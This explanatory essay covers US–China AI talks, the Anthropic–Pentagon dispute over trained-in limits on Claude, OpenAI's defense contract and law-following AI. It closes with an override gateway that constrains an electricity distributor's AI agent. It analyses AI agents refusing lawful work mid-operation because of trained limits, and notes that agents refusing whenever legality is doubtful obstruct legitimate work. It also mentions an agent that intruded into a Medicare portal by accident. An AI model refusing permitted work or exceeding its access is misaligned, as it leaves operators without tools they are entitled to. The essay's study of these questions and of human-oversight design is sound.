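The United States and China have begun talks on AI risks, but they have announced neither a ban on AI attacks against infrastructure nor a way to check compliance with one. Government talks on AI were among the main results of the presidents' summit in Beijing in May, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's Commerce Ministry said the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

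Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round, while the White House said "by November", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments' statements are otherwise nearly identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

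US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common test methods would help with later verification, but exchanging them gives neither side a right to inspect anything.

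The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese control network by accident, the way OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, Washington could warn Beijing before anyone mistook it for an attack. But the company would first have to notice the intrusion and tell its own government, and OpenAI was slow even to notice the Medicare breach.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in one interview he spoke of "any military decisions",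 then of "major military actions", and then of not launching a major operation without a human being involved. The last version would allow an officer to order an attack on a power grid and then leave an AI agent to choose every breaker to target.

Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Asia Society argues that both countries need agencies that can evaluate models,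 set thresholds and follow up, and that without them the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process".

The dispute over chips makes hardware checks harder to negotiate. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and that there was no major breakthrough in Shenzhen. A location check would help Washington enforce those restrictions, so Chinese negotiators have reason to see it as a trade weapon. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may still buy because China wants to develop its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind, but as Chinese developers switch to Chinese chips,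 a meter or location check built into American ones will cover less of the computing that Washington wants to monitor.

The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

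## Who should decide the rule, and who should hold the means to enforce it?

Whoever controls an enforcement mechanism can also use it to impose rules that nobody voted for. This problem led to a dispute in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that the AI company Anthropic remove two limits on what the military could do with its model Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government shut the company out of military work. The electricity distributor could face a similar conflict if its regulator, its managers and its model's supplier disagreed about which commands the agent may send.

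### Two limits and a deadline

In July 2025 the Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. In September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, citing a later court filing, reports that Anthropic says it then gave up all but two restrictions. The two it kept barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks a target without a person's decision. Anthropic did allow weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

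The argument sharpened after January 2026, when Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that the company put before the court identified it as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials began to ask whether they could count on the model during an operation. The final break took about a week, on the appeals court's timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes:

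1. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term.
2. On 26 February Amodei refused in public.
3. On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain. He accused the company of claiming a veto over military operations.
4. On 3 March he made the formal determination that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

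The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in work for the department. President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic argued in court that the Pentagon contradicted itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it.

### Two courts, two answers

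The government had relied on two procurement laws, and disputes under them go to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao; Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
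| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful (25 September) |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March while the case continued, and struck down the designation in August. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record behind the government's actions "slim". She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On those findings, the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech and a misuse of the statute.

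The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI safety. He pointed out that the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic throughout 2024 and 2025, when the company was already campaigning.

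The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because the two laws define the risk differently. But that difference doesn't reconcile the courts' findings about motive. One court saw punishment for speech in the same events that the other saw as a failed negotiation.

The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, though the Washington ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings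 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the panel's reading of the law stands unless the full court replaces it.

### Why the ruling turns on enforcement

Under the 2018 Act, a supply chain risk is the danger that anyone might sabotage a product, maliciously add functions its users don't want, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The manipulation must serve to spy on the product's users or to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate how it works. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, so the Act covers saboteurs and not a supplier that openly restricts its product. The majority read the word neutrally, as roughly to arrange, operate or control. On that reading the supplier's motives are irrelevant, and Katsas accepted that Anthropic's were noble.

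In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority then found the manipulation in Claude's training. Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", and noted that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved those cases. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority still considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

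If the limit had existed only in a contract and the Pentagon had broken it, Anthropic could have complained, sued or ended the contract, but Claude would have gone on working in the meantime. Once a supplier trains the limit into the model, the model may refuse, perhaps in the middle of an operation. In the majority's view, that possibility made Anthropic a security risk. Under the ruling, therefore, the better a supplier enforces its rule, the more clearly it fits the majority's definition of a security risk.

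But when the majority rejected the retaliation claim, it described the dispute as essentially about a contract. A supplier that refused the same term but built no enforcement into its model might still have lost the work, though the Pentagon would have found it harder to use the 2018 Act and extend the ban to other companies' military contracts.

Henderson thought Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading has the advantage of leaving ordinary products alone. A truck maker that caps its vehicles' speed also controls how they work, so the cap could count as manipulation under the majority's definition. Hegseth would still have had to find that excluding the maker was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But judges rarely second-guess such findings, so these conditions may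 do little to restrain a determined official.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems the day after Hegseth moved against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two match Anthropic's. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had refused, and OpenAI relies mainly on control of the technology:

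- The models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon can't install them on a drone.
- OpenAI runs the safety filters, including classifiers that it can update.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the military's users.
- OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms.

The wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the clause doesn't apply where none of them does. The Pentagon directive that the contract cites calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later secretary couldn't loosen the limit by rewriting the directive. On 2 March the two sides tightened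 the surveillance terms by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies.

OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment makes autonomous weapons impossible under the contract, because such a weapon would have to carry the model on board. That is true of a drone that loses its radio link, but a weapon that stays connected could take instructions from a model in a data centre, much as the distributor's breakers could take commands from a hosted agent. The filters and the cleared staff would then have to catch the misuse, and a classifier can't determine from a list of targets whether an officer has approved it.

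No court has examined this agreement, so we can only infer whether the majority's reasoning would apply to it. On the wording alone it would, and more easily than in Anthropic's case. OpenAI is a "person", its filters control what the product does, and it can change them while the military is using the model, which the government had conceded Anthropic could not do.

The Pentagon's consent protects OpenAI. The majority worried that Anthropic might block functions the Pentagon considered "contractually authorized", whereas the Pentagon signed a contract that leaves OpenAI in control of its filters. But the contract also promises the Pentagon use for all lawful purposes. Suppose a filter blocked an operation that military lawyers had approved, and OpenAI declined to switch it off. The Pentagon would then be in a contract dispute with a supplier that still controlled the filters, and the Act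 would not require the Pentagon to show that OpenAI had bad motives. OpenAI's arrangement is probably safe as long as the two sides agree about what is lawful. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not have been designated.

### Officials or suppliers?

The government's supporters think elected officials should decide and suppliers should comply. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Department of War, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This argument is strong because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and a commander needs to know before a battle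 which tools will work.

But the officials who demanded "all lawful uses" were part of the executive branch, and Congress had written neither that demand nor the limits on autonomous weapons. The executive branch also initially interprets the law for itself, often in secret. A promise to stay within the law is weaker when the party making it decides what the law allows and few outsiders can check that decision.

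Supporters of Anthropic's position reply that nobody has to sell a product for a use they consider dangerous. A supplier may also know better than its customer what the product can't do. *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin's March order, records that Anthropic told the court Claude isn't ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could also buy from another supplier, and did so within a day. This argument would be weaker if the few companies with the strongest models all adopted the same limits, because their terms would then work like legislation. A supplier could also build in limits that serve its own interests, and change them without a vote.

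Legislatures could settle much of this by writing the limits themselves. A statute binds every supplier and every secretary of war, and people can debate it before it takes effect. But legislators are slow, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons is still a Pentagon directive that a secretary can rewrite.

The differences are easier to see in the case of the electricity distributor. Suppose the region runs short of power on a freezing night, and the distributor must cut off 20,000 homes for an hour to prevent a wider blackout. An official emergency plan permits this. Suppose on another night a minister orders the distributor to cut off a district because it voted for the opposition.

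| Who has the last word | In the shortage | When the minister gives the order |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | The agent drafts the switching plan | The agent drafts the switching plan |
| The model's supplier | It depends on the supplier's training, and the distributor may find out only that night | The agent probably refuses |
| The legislature | The agent drafts the plan if the statute foresaw such a shortage | The order is illegal, but somebody still has to refuse it |

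If officials have the last word, the distributor gets a dependable tool, but the opposition district gets no protection. If the supplier has the last word, the district is safer, but the homes and the wider grid may depend on a training decision that nobody at the distributor knew about. The distributor can reduce that danger with a contract that requires the supplier to list the agent's built-in refusals and give notice before changing them. The distributor could then test how the agent handles shortages before winter.

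### An agent that obeys the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. These agents would rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse illegal instructions from anyone. The authors fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that breaks the law whenever its master wants it to.

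Their argument starts from the fact that unlawful orders in armies and governments have always needed people to carry them out, and some of those people refuse, leak the order or stall. A government that replaces them with obedient software loses this check without anyone voting to remove it. Punishing the person who gave the order isn't a full substitute, because officials often have immunity and the order may stay secret.

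Earlier scholars imagined translating statutes into code one rule at a time. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. They also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, as it does on companies, without necessarily giving the agents rights.

In the distributor's two cases, a law-following agent would draft the plan for the shortage and refuse the minister's order. Such an agent might also have suited the Pentagon, which had asked for all lawful uses and only those. But under the majority's reading of the 2018 Act, training an agent to refuse illegal orders would still be manipulation, because the supplier would be denying the user a function. Congress could fix this by exempting refusals of unlawful tasks.

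The hard cases are those where lawyers disagree. An agent that refuses whenever legality is in doubt would obstruct a great deal of legitimate work, while one that accepts its user's legal opinion would help with almost anything the user claimed was legal. Somebody also has to choose which legal sources the developer trains the agent on and whose interpretation counts, so the power to decide shifts to whoever makes those choices. The law also has gaps. The main AI laws don't forbid unattended switching, so a law-abiding agent could operate the distributor's breakers all night unless some other law or its instructions stopped it.

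### When nobody can disobey

Lawyers were arguing about rules built into technology long before language models. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig compared four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets, and architecture, by which he meant the built environment, including software. Drivers can ignore a speed limit and risk a fine, but a speed bump slows them whether or not they know the limit, and it also slows ambulances. Lessig summed up the role of software as "code is law". He worried that private companies would write these rules without the scrutiny that legislation gets. For instance, a digital lock on a book can prevent a student from copying a page that copyright law allows her to copy.

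Jonathan Zittrain took the argument further in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). He was concerned with products that stay connected to their makers, who can alter them after the sale. Such products allow three kinds of near-perfect enforcement. A maker can design the product so that a breach can't happen, remotely change products already sold, or use them to watch their owners. A court in Texas tried to use the second kind in 2006, when it ordered the satellite television company EchoStar, which had lost a patent case, to disable the recording function in boxes already in customers' homes. An appeals court put the order on hold.

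Zittrain objects that people accept many laws partly because enforcement is loose. Police overlook trivial breaches, juries acquit, and citizens who openly break a bad law can force legislators to reconsider it. With perfect enforcement, a mistake in the rule applies to everyone at once, and nobody can expose it by disobeying. The owner also gets no hearing before the rule is enforced.

This objection is much stronger against some AI rules than others. A model that refuses to discuss a banned subject blocks every user, including historians and dissidents. The breaker rule restricts only AI agents, so if the gateway wrongly refuses "open breaker 14", the engineer can still sign an approval or operate the breaker from her own desk, and nobody loses a freedom worth protecting. Most of Zittrain's criticism therefore doesn't apply to rules that bind only AI agents and leave people another way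 to act.

The remaining case is an emergency in which no person can act in time. Courts in many countries excuse someone who breaks a rule to prevent a much greater harm, and they judge the emergency afterwards. A gateway can't make such an exception unless its designers provide for emergencies in advance.

### The fire and the empty control room

When a storm has emptied the control room and a broken line is sparking beside a forest, the distributor should first seek ordinary approval remotely. If two on-call engineers keep signing keys at home, most such emergencies can be handled without an exception to the breaker rule. An emergency override, for the remaining cases, is an exception, so the legislature or the regulator has to authorise it openly.

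Other fields already let people override rules, subject to later review. American aviation rules let a pilot in an emergency depart from any flight rule as far as the emergency requires, and the regulator can then demand a written report. Many hospital record systems have a "break-glass" function that lets doctors open the file of a patient who isn't theirs if they state a reason, and flags the access for review. Both depend on a person who can lose a licence or a job. Because an AI agent can lose neither, the distributor has to answer for what the override does.

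A little arithmetic helps to decide which commands an override should cover. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *B* the harm that the command would then prevent, and *C* the harm it would do if the emergency is false. Acting without approval does more good than harm on average when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

If a forest fire is 99 times as bad as a needless power cut, opening the breaker is worthwhile once the chance of a fire exceeds 1%. Closing a breaker could restore a district's power an hour earlier, but it could also kill someone touching the line. If a death is 9,999 times as bad as that hour's delay, the agent would need to be more than 99.99% sure that the line is clear, and no sensor can detect whether a crew has gone back to it. An override should therefore be able to open breakers but never energise a line.

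At exactly the 1% threshold, the agent would cut off the district 99 times unnecessarily for every real fire, which customers would not accept. Setting the threshold means weighing the loss of a forest against leaving houses cold, so the regulator should make that choice, not the gateway's programmers.

On the night itself, the override could work like this:

1. At 03:02 the agent asks to open breaker 14 and cites a broken line. The gateway holds the command and telephones both engineers on call.
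2. Nobody answers within 90 seconds. The gateway checks two signals that the agent can't alter, such as the current at the substation and a heat sensor beside the line.
3. Both signals agree. Breaker 14 is on the regulator's emergency list, which leaves out any breaker that supplies a hospital, and nobody has used the override in the past 24 hours.
4. The gateway opens the breaker. It then blocks all further commands from the agent and sounds an alarm at the homes of the engineers and the duty manager.
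5. It saves the readings, the request and the unanswered calls, and sends a hash of the record to the regulator, so that nobody can rewrite the record unnoticed.
6. Only a person can close the breaker again, after a crew has inspected the line.

The limit of one use a day means that an attacker who fakes both signals can cause only one local power cut a day, but also that in a storm with ten broken lines, nine may go on sparking. A higher limit would save more forest but would also let an attacker open more breakers.

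The later review matters as much as the limits, and the Anthropic case shows how it can lose its value. Under the 2018 Act, the Pentagon must normally notify a supplier and hear its reply before excluding it. The Act's emergency override lets a secretary act first and give notice afterwards if national security is urgently at stake, and Hegseth used it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court found the Pentagon had failed to follow the required procedures but called the error harmless. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic says the majority's reason was that an earlier hearing wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind. If that reason were always enough, an official could skip the hearing whenever he was sure of his decision.

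Someone outside the company should therefore review the distributor's use of the override and decide within a few days whether the emergency was real and whether the engineers should have been reachable. If the reviewer finds that the distributor relied on the override to avoid paying for a night shift, the regulator should take the override away.

Somebody must also control the gateway's settings, including the emergency list. A manager who could change them alone might widen the list to save money, and a minister who could do so might use that power against a district that supports the opposition. The gateway could be set to accept a change only when both the distributor and the regulator have signed it, and to publish every change. The model's supplier would hold no signing key. It could still decline to sell its model for unattended switching, and train the model to refuse such work,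 provided it told the distributor before they signed the contract.
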